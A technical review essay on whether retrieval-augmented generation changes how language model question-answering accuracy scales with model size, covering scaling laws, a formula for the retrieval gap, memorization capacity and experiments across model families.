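# Does retrieval change how language model accuracy scales with model size?

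## Scaling laws, question answering and retrieval

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to improve these predictions. The network also learns facts from the text, so it can usually name the capital of Mongolia, for example, without looking it up. Models with more parameters answer more such questions correctly.

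In retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can take the answer from that text instead of recalling it. Researchers call the task closed-book when the model answers from its parameters alone and open-book when it also has retrieved text. Closed-book accuracy rises fairly regularly with model size, and the subject here is what happens to that trend when models of every size are given retrieved text.

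### The laws for loss

The regularity has a mathematical form, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out by training models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured loss: the average, over a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When neither data nor training time held the model back, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

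L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. The formula predicts a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion. This means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 6% to about 9%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training data (exponent 0.095) and for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (exponent 0.050). Formulas like these, which predict a model's performance from its size, data or compute, are called scaling laws.

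The advice from Kaplan's group on how to spend a compute budget did not hold up as well. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model and which developers normally lower during a run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than a shorter run with a suitable schedule would have reached. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Most of the models Kaplan's group trained were also very small.

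Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited parameters and data because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite training data. For DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, these terms are 0.05 and 0.25, which gives a total of 1.99. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. The formula thus predicts a lower loss for a model a quarter the size trained with the same compute, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

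*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits Hoffmann's full set of runs well, but that its predictions of larger runs from smaller ones get less accurate as the gap in compute widens.

We can no longer safely assume that a current model was trained at Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that training a smaller model for longer can be worthwhile when it will serve many users. Two models with the same number of parameters may therefore have been trained on very different amounts of text, so a plot of accuracy against size can confuse the effect of size with the effect of the amount of training text.

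### From loss to accuracy

Neither law predicts how many questions a model will get right. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and few of those tokens are answers to factual questions. Accuracy also counts each answer as either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 5% and some wrong answer 40%, and a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.2, but both models are still wrong if they give their most likely answer. A slightly larger model may then get the question right with hardly any further change in loss.

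Then there are the bounds. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on a four-option test it starts at 25%, because guessing earns that much. A curve that has to begin at one level and finish at another tends to come out S-shaped when one plots it against the logarithm of compute. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, fitted such a curve to the closed-book scores of their own models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

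accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 × log10(C / C0))), with C0 = 2.48 × 10^22 operations

The curve's floor is chance accuracy, and its ceiling is 94.07% rather than 100% because the exam's answer key contains errors. Accuracy is 59.5% at C0, and the tenfold increases in compute just before and just after C0 each add 13 points. The next two tenfold increases add 10 and 6 points, so someone who tested models only around C0 would see a straight line and might well extend it too far. The largest model that Fang and colleagues trained falls partway through the 10-point step, so the 6-point gain is entirely extrapolated.

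Log-linear scaling means that accuracy rises by about the same number of points each time compute or size grows by a fixed factor. This holds only in the middle of the S-curve, and the same is true of other bounded scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-curve in log compute for the pass rates of models trained with reinforcement learning.

The most systematic recent work on how accuracy scales comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, one short formula described accuracy Q (rescaled, on multiple-choice tests, so that chance counts as zero):

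−log Q = A / C^α

This formula also gives an S-shaped curve, though a lopsided one. If −log Q halves with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy might rise from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The steps from 14% to 37% and from 37% to 61% are nearly equal, and the others are smaller. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs that used less compute and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and 2.6 on the factual quiz TriviaQA. Predicting loss and then converting it to accuracy gave errors roughly three times as large.

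Other studies find that accuracy scales less predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on how task performance changes with loss and found a close fit to a linear law (after a suitable transformation) in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also rejects the assumption that a model's average loss determines its score on every task, calling it too rigid. These findings conflict less than they appear to with those of Krajewski and colleagues, who used one training recipe throughout, predicted accuracy directly from compute, and left out runs that scored barely above chance. Krajewski and colleagues also did not test retrieval, and they warn that their exponents may depend on the recipe.

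For factual recall, the S-curve depends on how much has been written about a topic as well as on model size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, average quality rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. On individual topics, quality followed an S-curve in a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and the amount of scholarly work on the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models produce templates. Eight of the nine political science references from the smallest model were the same 1971 book with different years.

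Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to interference. A network has to store more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so facts overlap. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and a larger network has less background noise. They acknowledge that the S-curve is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. In practice, the explanation implies that models must be much larger to learn rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. According to the fitted curve, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic.

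Language models may also answer incorrectly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts it tested, yet fail to recall 26–34% of them when asked directly. Letting the models reason first reduces that to 11–12%. Between 1 and 27 billion parameters, by contrast, growth mostly helps models encode more facts, with the share not encoded falling from 85% to 23%. Retrieved text could therefore help a small model by supplying a fact it lacks, and a large one by helping it recall a fact it has already encoded.

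### One question through a retrieval pipeline

A human annotator wrote the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" for OpenAI's SimpleQA, one of the tests below. The answer is Michio Sugeno. A closed-book model receives only the question, while an open-book system does most of its processing before the question arrives.

First, a program cuts a large collection of documents, the datastore, into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. Singh and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, and Fang and colleagues used one with 0.6 billion. The vectors go into an index, a data structure for fast comparison. Fang and colleagues compared the question with every vector in the index. Singh and colleagues used a compressed index, which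 saves memory and time but can miss a good match.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. In top-k search, the index then returns the k chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. One of them may be a page that lists the award's winners, while the rest may concern Frank Rosenblatt, other IEEE awards, or the same award in another year. Singh and colleagues kept the top five chunks. Fang and colleagues took the top hundred and passed them to a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each chunk together and sorts the candidates again. Reranking raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 65.7% to 74.0% on OpenAI's test.

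Finally, the system places the chosen chunks before the question and gives both to the language model. The model may output Sugeno's name, pick the winner from the wrong year, or answer from its training data without using the passages. In experiments that use the same retriever for every model, model size affects only this last step. If the search missed the right page, a larger model can't retrieve it, though it may have learned the answer in training.

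### The question sets

Most of the experiments draw on the same half-dozen collections of questions, and these do not all measure the same thing.

Natural Questions (real queries to Google's search engine) and TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts) are the oldest tests of plain recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) and *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by models, describe both tests as saturated. Strong models score near the top of the S-curve on a saturated test, so retrieval can add little to their accuracy.

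PopQA tests recall of obscure facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced it because questions about famous people and places dominate sets like Natural Questions. Its 14,000 questions are built from facts in Wikidata, a public database, using fixed templates for 16 relationships, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. PopQA measures how well known each subject is by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The answers for some relationships are easy to guess, because a person's name, for example, often indicates their country.

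The Rosenblatt question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions built by Wei and colleagues. Each question has a single answer that does not change over time. The question writers made the set hard by keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Larger models score much higher on it. In 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 8.6%. Models may also decline to answer, so a low score can reflect a tendency to decline as well as a lack of knowledge. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, declined 75% of the time and scored 5.1%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later removed wrong labels and near-duplicates to produce a cleaner set of 1,000 questions.

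*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions that require the model to combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article, including questions that compare two things. If the retriever finds only one of the articles, the model may still be unable to answer.

Fang's curve is based on MMLU, an exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects that test both recall and reasoning. Chinchilla's 2022 results reflect this mix, ranging from 92% on US foreign policy to 31% on abstract algebra, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. An MMLU average therefore combines subjects where looking up a fact is enough to answer a question with others where it may not be.

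### Three ways to change a curve

Suppose closed-book accuracy on some test is 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% for four models, each ten times the size of the last. Retrieval could raise every model's accuracy by the same amount. If it adds 15 points, the open-book scores are 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%, and each tenfold increase in size still adds 10 points. The retrieval gap, open-book accuracy minus closed-book accuracy, is then 15 points at every size.

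Retrieval could also change the slope. Open-book scores of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% would mean that retrieval helps the smallest model most and that a tenfold increase in size adds 5 points instead of 10. We would expect this if retrieved text substitutes for memory. The slope could just as well get steeper if small models cannot use the retrieved text. The direction can even depend on the measure. When Singh and colleagues fitted a scaling law with a term for retrieval, retrieval raised the probability of the right answer more for small models but raised accuracy more for large ones.

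A constant benefit from retrieval could mean a constant gain in accuracy or a constant multiple of training compute, and the two are easy to confuse. If retrieval were always equivalent to five times the training compute, it would move every model the same horizontal distance on Fang's curve, but accuracy would rise by 9 points at the midpoint and only about 2 points for a model with a thousand times the midpoint's compute.

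Retrieval could also change the ceiling, the maximum accuracy that models approach as they grow. Even very large models have low closed-book accuracy on events that happened after training ended, and a datastore that covers those events removes that limit. Retrieval can also lower the ceiling if misleading passages cause a model to get questions wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory. Over a narrow range of model sizes, a higher ceiling is hard to distinguish from a sideways shift, since both put the open-book curve above the closed-book one. The difference becomes clear only near the ceiling, and few of the controlled experiments include models in that range.

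## Why the retrieval gap can grow and then shrink

A larger model answers more questions correctly without retrieval, which leaves fewer questions where retrieval can help. It may also use retrieved text better. The first effect narrows the retrieval gap and the second would widen it, and simple algebra shows which is larger.

### A formula for the gap

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, called the questions a model gets right without retrieval "known" and those it gets wrong "unknown". The net effect of retrieval is the gain on unknown questions minus the loss on known ones, each weighted by that group's share of the test.

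The gain depends on two things, because the retriever has to find the answer and the model has to use it. Let K be closed-book accuracy, written as a fraction, and define three more fractions:

- The hit rate, h, is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer.
- The use rate, u, is the share of unknown questions that the model gets right when the text contains the answer.
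- The distraction loss, d, is the share of known questions that the model gets wrong once it has the text.

The model keeps K(1 − d) of its known answers and gains (1 − K)hu from the unknown questions, so

open-book accuracy = K(1 − d) + (1 − K)hu

retrieval gap = (1 − K)hu − Kd

On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with K = 0.3, h = 0.8, u = 0.8 and d = 0.1 answers 300 correctly without retrieval. With retrieval, it loses 30 of those to distraction. The retriever finds the answer for 560 of the other 700 questions, and the model uses 448 of those. Its score rises from 300 to 718, a gap of about 42 percentage points.

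Pandey's equation has a single number in place of hu. The split into finding and using, and the conclusions drawn from it, extend that equation and are not Pandey's results.

### When the gap widens and when it narrows

Suppose first that every model uses retrieved text perfectly and nothing distracts it, so u = 1 and d = 0. The formula becomes

open-book accuracy = h + (1 − h)K

Open-book accuracy is a linear function of closed-book accuracy, K. If closed-book accuracy rises by a constant number of points with each tenfold increase in model size, open-book accuracy also rises by a constant amount, but one only (1 − h) times as large, where h is the hit rate. With a hit rate of 80%, four models that score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% closed-book would score 86%, 88%, 90% and 92% with retrieval. Accuracy still rises log-linearly with size, but at a fifth of the closed-book slope, and the gap narrows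 from 56 points to 32. Model size matters less as the hit rate rises, and has no effect when the hit rate is 100%.

Perfect use is a generous assumption for small models, since it implies that a model that knows nothing would score 80%. If u grows with size while d stays at zero, the gap is (1 − K)hu. The hit rate h is the same for every model, so the gap widens only if u grows by a larger factor than the unknown share, 1 − K, shrinks by. Between a model with K = 0.1 and one with K = 0.3, the unknown share falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so u must grow by more than 29%. That seems quite possible for a small model that often fails to use the text. Between K = 0.3 and K = 0.7, u would have to grow 2.3-fold, which is impossible for a model that uses 80% of the answers it receives, because u cannot exceed 1.

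The gap therefore cannot exceed h(1 − K), whatever happens to u and d. With h = 0.8, a gap of 42 points is impossible once closed-book accuracy, K, passes 48%. If K keeps rising, the gap must eventually shrink. But on questions about events after training ended, K may stay near zero at every model size, in which case the gap need not narrow.

Distraction makes the gap start to shrink sooner. The same d removes more points of accuracy as K grows, because the model has more correct answers to lose. Retrieval lowers accuracy overall once closed-book accuracy K exceeds hu / (hu + d). With a hit rate h of 80%, that threshold is 94% for a model with u = 0.95 and d = 0.05, and 52% for a model with u = 0.4 and d = 0.3.

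### Three invented models and three measures

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe three models that use the same retriever, which has a hit rate of 80%. The larger models use retrieved text better and make fewer errors because of distracting text.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy (K) | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Use rate (u) | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Distraction loss (d) | 30% | 10% | 5% |
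| Points gained on unknown questions | 28.8 | 44.8 | 22.8 |
| Points lost on known questions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Open-book accuracy | 35.8% | 71.8% | 89.3% |
| Retrieval gap, in points | 25.8 | 41.8 | 19.3 |
| Error ratio | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 258% | 139% | 28% |

The gap grows from 26 points to 42 and then falls to 19. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would conclude that retrieval steepens the scaling curve, and someone who tested only the medium and large ones would conclude that it flattens the curve.

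The answer also depends on whether we measure the gap, the error ratio or the relative gain, all of which come from the same six accuracies. The error ratio, open-book errors divided by closed-book errors, falls with each increase in model size. Retrieval removes 29% of the small model's errors, 60% of the medium model's and 64% of the large model's, so its benefit keeps growing on this measure. Relative gain, the gap divided by closed-book accuracy, shrinks with each increase.

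Some algebra shows why the error ratio behaves differently from the gap:

error ratio = 1 − hu + dK / (1 − K)

Without distraction, the error ratio is 1 − hu. It doesn't depend on K, so it measures how well the retriever and the model work together, regardless of how much the model knew beforehand. With perfect use, it stays at 0.2 for all four models in the earlier example, even as their retrieval gap falls by 24 points. With distraction, the last term becomes large as K approaches 1. A model with 95% closed-book accuracy and the large model's u and d would have an error ratio of 1.19, so retrieval would add errors.

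Relative gain is the least informative of the three measures because a low starting score inflates it and it tends to fall as models improve. The gap is useful for estimating how many more questions a system will answer correctly with retrieval, and the error ratio is useful for studying the failures that remain. Fitting a scaling law still requires the open-book scores themselves.

### Retrievers and models find the same facts easy

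The weakest assumption in the formula is that a single hit rate applies to every question. Retrievers find common facts most easily, which models are also most likely to know already. The gain depends on the hit rate for questions the model can't answer on its own, which may be much lower than the average.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* contains the figures needed to check this for one model, OpenAI's GPT-3 (version davinci-003). The researchers ran it on PopQA alone and again with one Wikipedia paragraph from Contriever, a neural retriever. They sorted the questions by whether GPT-3 was right each time, and counted how often the paragraph contained the answer:

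| | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Right alone, wrong with the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong alone, right with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

These figures give a hit rate of 63% on the questions GPT-3 knew and 31% on the questions it did not, with an average of 42%. The use rate was about 0.73 and the distraction loss about 0.29. With the average hit rate, the formula predicts a gap of 10 points, but the real gap was 7. With the hit rate for unknown questions, it predicts 5. The other 2 points come from questions that GPT-3 got right the second time even though the paragraph did not contain the answer, which the formula counts as wrong.

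The table also shows that d varies with the retrieved paragraph, even for a single model. GPT-3 lost about 7% of its known answers when the paragraph contained the answer and 68% when it did not. Pandey likewise found that the distraction loss of a 7-billion-parameter model depended on the passage. A better retriever can therefore widen the gap both by supplying more missing answers and by misleading the model less often. Another option is to skip retrieval on questions the model can already answer. Doing this perfectly would have raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA from 34% to 51%, whereas retrieving for every question raised it to 41%.

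Overlap between the questions a model can answer closed-book and those the retriever finds answers to can change the slope as well as the gap. In the earlier case of perfect use without distraction, a system answers every question in either group. Consider a hit rate of 50% and two models, a smaller one with 30% closed-book accuracy and a larger one with 50%. If hits are unrelated to what the models can answer closed-book, open-book accuracy rises from 65% to 75% with the larger model. If the retriever finds every answer that either model can give closed-book, open-book accuracy is 50% for both, because the retriever was already supplying the answers that the larger model adds. Real systems presumably fall between these cases, so the factor of (1 − h) probably understates how much retrieval flattens the curve when models use text well.

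The overlap depends on the type of retriever. *RPDR* (2026) compared neural retrievers with BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 did better than all the standard neural retrievers on questions about rare entities, but worse on the rest. After targeted training, RPDR's own neural retriever beat BM25 on the rare-entity questions by 11.9% in how often the top ten results contained the needed information.

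Neural retrievers also miss some subjects consistently. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a retriever placed a Wikipedia subject among the top 50 of 800 candidates when the query was a related subject. A church, for example, should come up for "Romanesque architecture". Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. The misses could be predicted from a subject's vector alone, which is evidence against treating them as random. It means that some subjects sit in parts of the vector space that searches seldom reach. The queries were not questions, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to the hit rate on a test like PopQA.

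Retrieval can still help more with rare facts, even if it finds them less often, because the model knows fewer of them to begin with. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base. For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, retrieval added 3.8% on the full test and 18.8% on entities with sparse entries in Wikidata. Retrieval failures still caused 72% of the remaining errors.

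### How many facts fit in a model

Theory gives a reason why K rises with model size, and a reason why adding parameters is an inefficient way to gain facts.

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a lower limit by counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Every possible set of facts needs a setting of its own, so a model that can store any set of facts about n people must satisfy

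P ≥ (n / b) × (bits of information per person)

The number of bits per person is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the number of possible values for each attribute. In the experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. This comes to about 31 bits per person, or an average of 7.8 per fact. Storing the facts about twice as many people takes at least twice as many parameters.

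The theorem covers the worst case, in which facts follow no pattern. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share attributes, smaller models could store the data. The proof also doesn't show whether training will find the right parameter values. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses the same counting argument and adds a construction that comes close to the limit, storing F facts in a number of parameters proportional to F log F. The extra logarithm is consistent with the linear law because each fact carries more bits when the number of possible answers grows with the number of facts.

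Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store in practice by training them from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They proved a theorem that converts a model's loss on names and attributes into a minimum number of bits that the model must have stored. From the measured losses, they found that models of many depths and widths stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times.

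At that rate a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Models trained on ordinary text may store much less. Allen-Zhu and Li measured lower capacities under less favourable conditions:

- With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.
- When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000.
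- Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, while compressing them to 8 bits did no harm.

Rare facts appear only a few times in ordinary web text and are surrounded by junk, so storing them takes far more parameters than it would at 2 bits per parameter. The PopQA results fit this. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

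Storage can grow in proportion to model size while accuracy grows with the logarithm of size if a few facts account for most questions. Suppose there are a million facts, and the second most popular comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A model that stores the top 1,000 can answer 52% of questions. Storing 10,000 raises this to 68%, and 100,000 to 84%, so each tenfold increase adds 16 points. This idealised example shows how a fixed number of bits per parameter can produce log-linear accuracy.

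Storage matters less for the largest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether a model has encoded a fact by giving it the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. By this test, frontier models had encoded rare facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones. When they were asked ordinary questions, their recall was often more than 25 points lower for rare facts than for popular ones. Reasoning first helps models recall rare facts, so K depends on how the model answers as well as on its size. A retrieval gap measured without reasoning may shrink once the same model is allowed to reason.

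### Looking facts up instead

Houliston and colleagues also proved that a model can look up facts without needing more parameters as the number of facts grows. They designed a transformer, the standard type of network for language models, that reads a question such as "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", identifies the attribute, writes a database query, copies the name into it, and copies the returned value into its answer. It needs at most eight layers, and its parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. The parameter count does not depend on the number of people, because the network copies names instead of storing them.

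In the gap formula, this is the case h = 1, u = 1 and d = 0, where open-book accuracy is 100% for any model large enough to do the copying. The theorem assumes that the database is always correct and that questions follow fixed templates. It proves that a suitable network exists, not that training would produce it. Documents on the web meet neither assumption, so the result supports the claim that lookup needs little model size in principle more than it predicts how search-based systems will perform. *T1* (2025) gives a similar proof for arithmetic. To check sums of two numbers below M, a model without a calculator must memorise an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³, while a model with a calculator need not memorise any.

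Houliston and colleagues tested their theory on tiny models of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. Models that had to memorise facts needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact, so they stored roughly 1 bit per parameter. For models with a lookup tool, the number of parameters needed grew until about 1,000 facts and then stayed nearly constant.

The turning point at 1,000 facts came from a change in what the models learned. With fewer facts in training, models with the tool still memorised the database, and they did worse on new databases than a program that always gives the same answer. With more facts they learned the general rule for writing a query, and their accuracy carried over to new databases. The use rate can depend on what training rewards as well as on size, so two models with the same number of parameters may have very different retrieval gaps.

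## Existing models of many sizes, with and without retrieved text

According to the gap formula, the benefit of retrieval can grow with model size and then shrink. The easiest way to check this is to take existing models that come in several sizes and give each one the same questions with and without retrieved text. Most such comparisons date from 2022 and 2023, so their absolute scores are outdated, but the way the gap changed with size is still informative. Later studies confirm some of the patterns and qualify others.

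### Gopher with Google Search

Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested the widest range of sizes in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*. They used six models from the Gopher family, with 44 million, 117 million, 400 million, 1 billion, 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. All six were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same text collection, and none was specially trained to use search results.

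The system sent each question word for word to Google, downloaded the top 20 pages and cut them into paragraphs of six sentences. It kept the 50 paragraphs whose wording best matched the question and gave them to the model one at a time. Each prompt began with 15 examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer. The model wrote four answers per paragraph, for a total of 200, and the system chose the one the model gave the highest probability. For a fair comparison, the closed-book models also wrote 200 answers, and the most probable one counted.

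The 280-billion model had these scores, in per cent:

| | Closed-book | Open-book | Open-book, better ranking | Correct passage supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking test with three possible verdicts. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that link unrelated facts, such as whether a sloth could watch a whole episode of *Scrubs* underwater. The "better ranking" column combines each answer's probability with several other probabilities. The most useful of these was the probability of the question given the paragraph and the proposed answer, which is a way to check that the three fit together.

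These gaps are small given how good the search results were. For 85% of the Natural Questions, at least one of the 50 paragraphs contained the answer, so under the formula, the gap could have been as large as 63 points. It was actually 7 points, or 13 with the better ranking. When the model wrote only one answer, from one paragraph, the gap was 1.4 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from the system around the model, which had it generate many candidate answers and chose well among them.

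Search results helped small models greatly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. With them, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the closed-book 280-billion-parameter model on both tests, and the 1-billion model also beat it on Natural Questions. Five paragraphs were enough for the 7-billion model to beat the 280-billion model on Natural Questions, using no more compute per question.

Because the two models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 40 times as much compute to train. The compute multiplier for the 7-billion model on Natural Questions was therefore above 40, at least within this family. That figure overstates the benefit of retrieval, because Gopher was much too large for its training data by Chinchilla's standard. A closed-book model with a better ratio of size to training data could probably have reached 25.8% with less compute.

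Accuracy with retrieval on Natural Questions must also have been fairly flat across model sizes. The 1-billion-parameter model with retrieval already scored above 25.8%, so a 280-fold increase in size can have added at most 7 points, or 13 with the better ranking.

The pattern reversed on FEVER and StrategyQA, where retrieval helped larger models more. The smaller models scored around chance without retrieval, and search results did little for them. Gains appeared mostly at 7 billion parameters and above, and reached 7.5 points on FEVER and 3.6 on StrategyQA for the largest model. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that retrieval can help a model that already reasons well but can't make up for a general lack of reasoning ability. In the formula's terms, the small models had a use rate close to zero on these tasks.

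The family has no model between 7 and 280 billion parameters. On either kind of question, the gap could rise and fall within that 40-fold range, and many later open models fall in it.

Lazaridou and colleagues also gave the largest model questions whose answers depend on the date. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 28.1% on the full set, and from 15.8% to 22.4% on questions about 2021 or later, a period after its training data ended. The larger improvement on the later questions fits the formula, but there were only 80 such questions, so it amounts to about five more correct answers.

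### Do larger models gain less?

Meta's Llama models fill part of the gap in the Gopher range. *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared versions with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each for a few hundred steps on tasks such as question answering and summarisation, often with retrieved passages in the prompt. Some of these passages were wrong, which trained the models to rely on what they had memorised instead. A neural retriever then searched 399 million chunks of Wikipedia and other web text.

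Retrieval helped models of all three sizes, and it helped the smaller ones more. With more than one retrieved chunk, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the original 65-billion-parameter model without retrieval on several tasks. Part of that advantage came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone raised the 65-billion-parameter model's average score on the six development tasks from 16.6 to 29.0 when the prompt contained no examples and no retrieved text.

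The effect of retrieval also depended on the task here. On Zero-Shot RE and T-REx, which ask for a single fact about a named subject, retrieval brought the small models close to the large ones. On HotpotQA and Wizard of Wikipedia, a test of conversation about factual topics, the larger models kept a clear advantage. This fits the idea that looking up one fact takes little model capacity, while combining several facts takes more.

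The benefit of retrieval declines even more strongly with size in newer models that accept images. In *M4-RAG*, Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) tested several model families, including Gemma 3 at 4 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL at 3 to 72 billion. The questions, in 42 languages, were about pictures of food, places and other cultural subjects, and the best retrievers searched Wikipedia with both the picture and the question. Retrieval helped small models, but the largest ones did as well or better without it. Models that reason before answering continued to benefit from retrieval up to larger sizes. One caption describes consistent gains at every size, which contradicts the paper's abstract and analysis.

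Every model, including the largest, did best when Anugraha and colleagues supplied relevant information directly, although for one of the two question sets another model had written that information with access to the correct answer. With ordinary retrieval, larger models were less likely to correct their mistakes. This may be because retrieval found helpful text less often, rather than because larger models made less use of it, since the questions that a large model still gets wrong tend to be hard for retrievers too.

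*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) reports that retrieval brought GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, up to the level of larger models at sorting messages into seven categories of risk. The larger models gained little. This is a smaller piece of evidence, and it bears less on factual recall because the task is classification.

On medical exams, by contrast, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found that retrieval often lowered the multiple-choice accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection searched. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B stayed within 1 or 2 points of their scores without retrieval. The change in accuracy from retrieval thus rose with size, but only from negative to about zero. Retrieved text distracted the larger models less, and it could have added little to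 their scores. Pandey likewise found that retrieval did more harm than good for models below 7 billion parameters, because they so often failed to use the passages.

Small models therefore do not always gain the most from retrieval. They did among the Llama models on single-fact questions, where even 7 billion parameters were enough to extract an answer.

### Rare facts and common facts

How often a fact appears in the training data has a large effect on both memory and retrieval, but an average over a whole test hides this. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured this frequency. For a question about the city where Dante was born, for example, their program counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since in a hand check of documents for 300 questions, 33% contained enough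 information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

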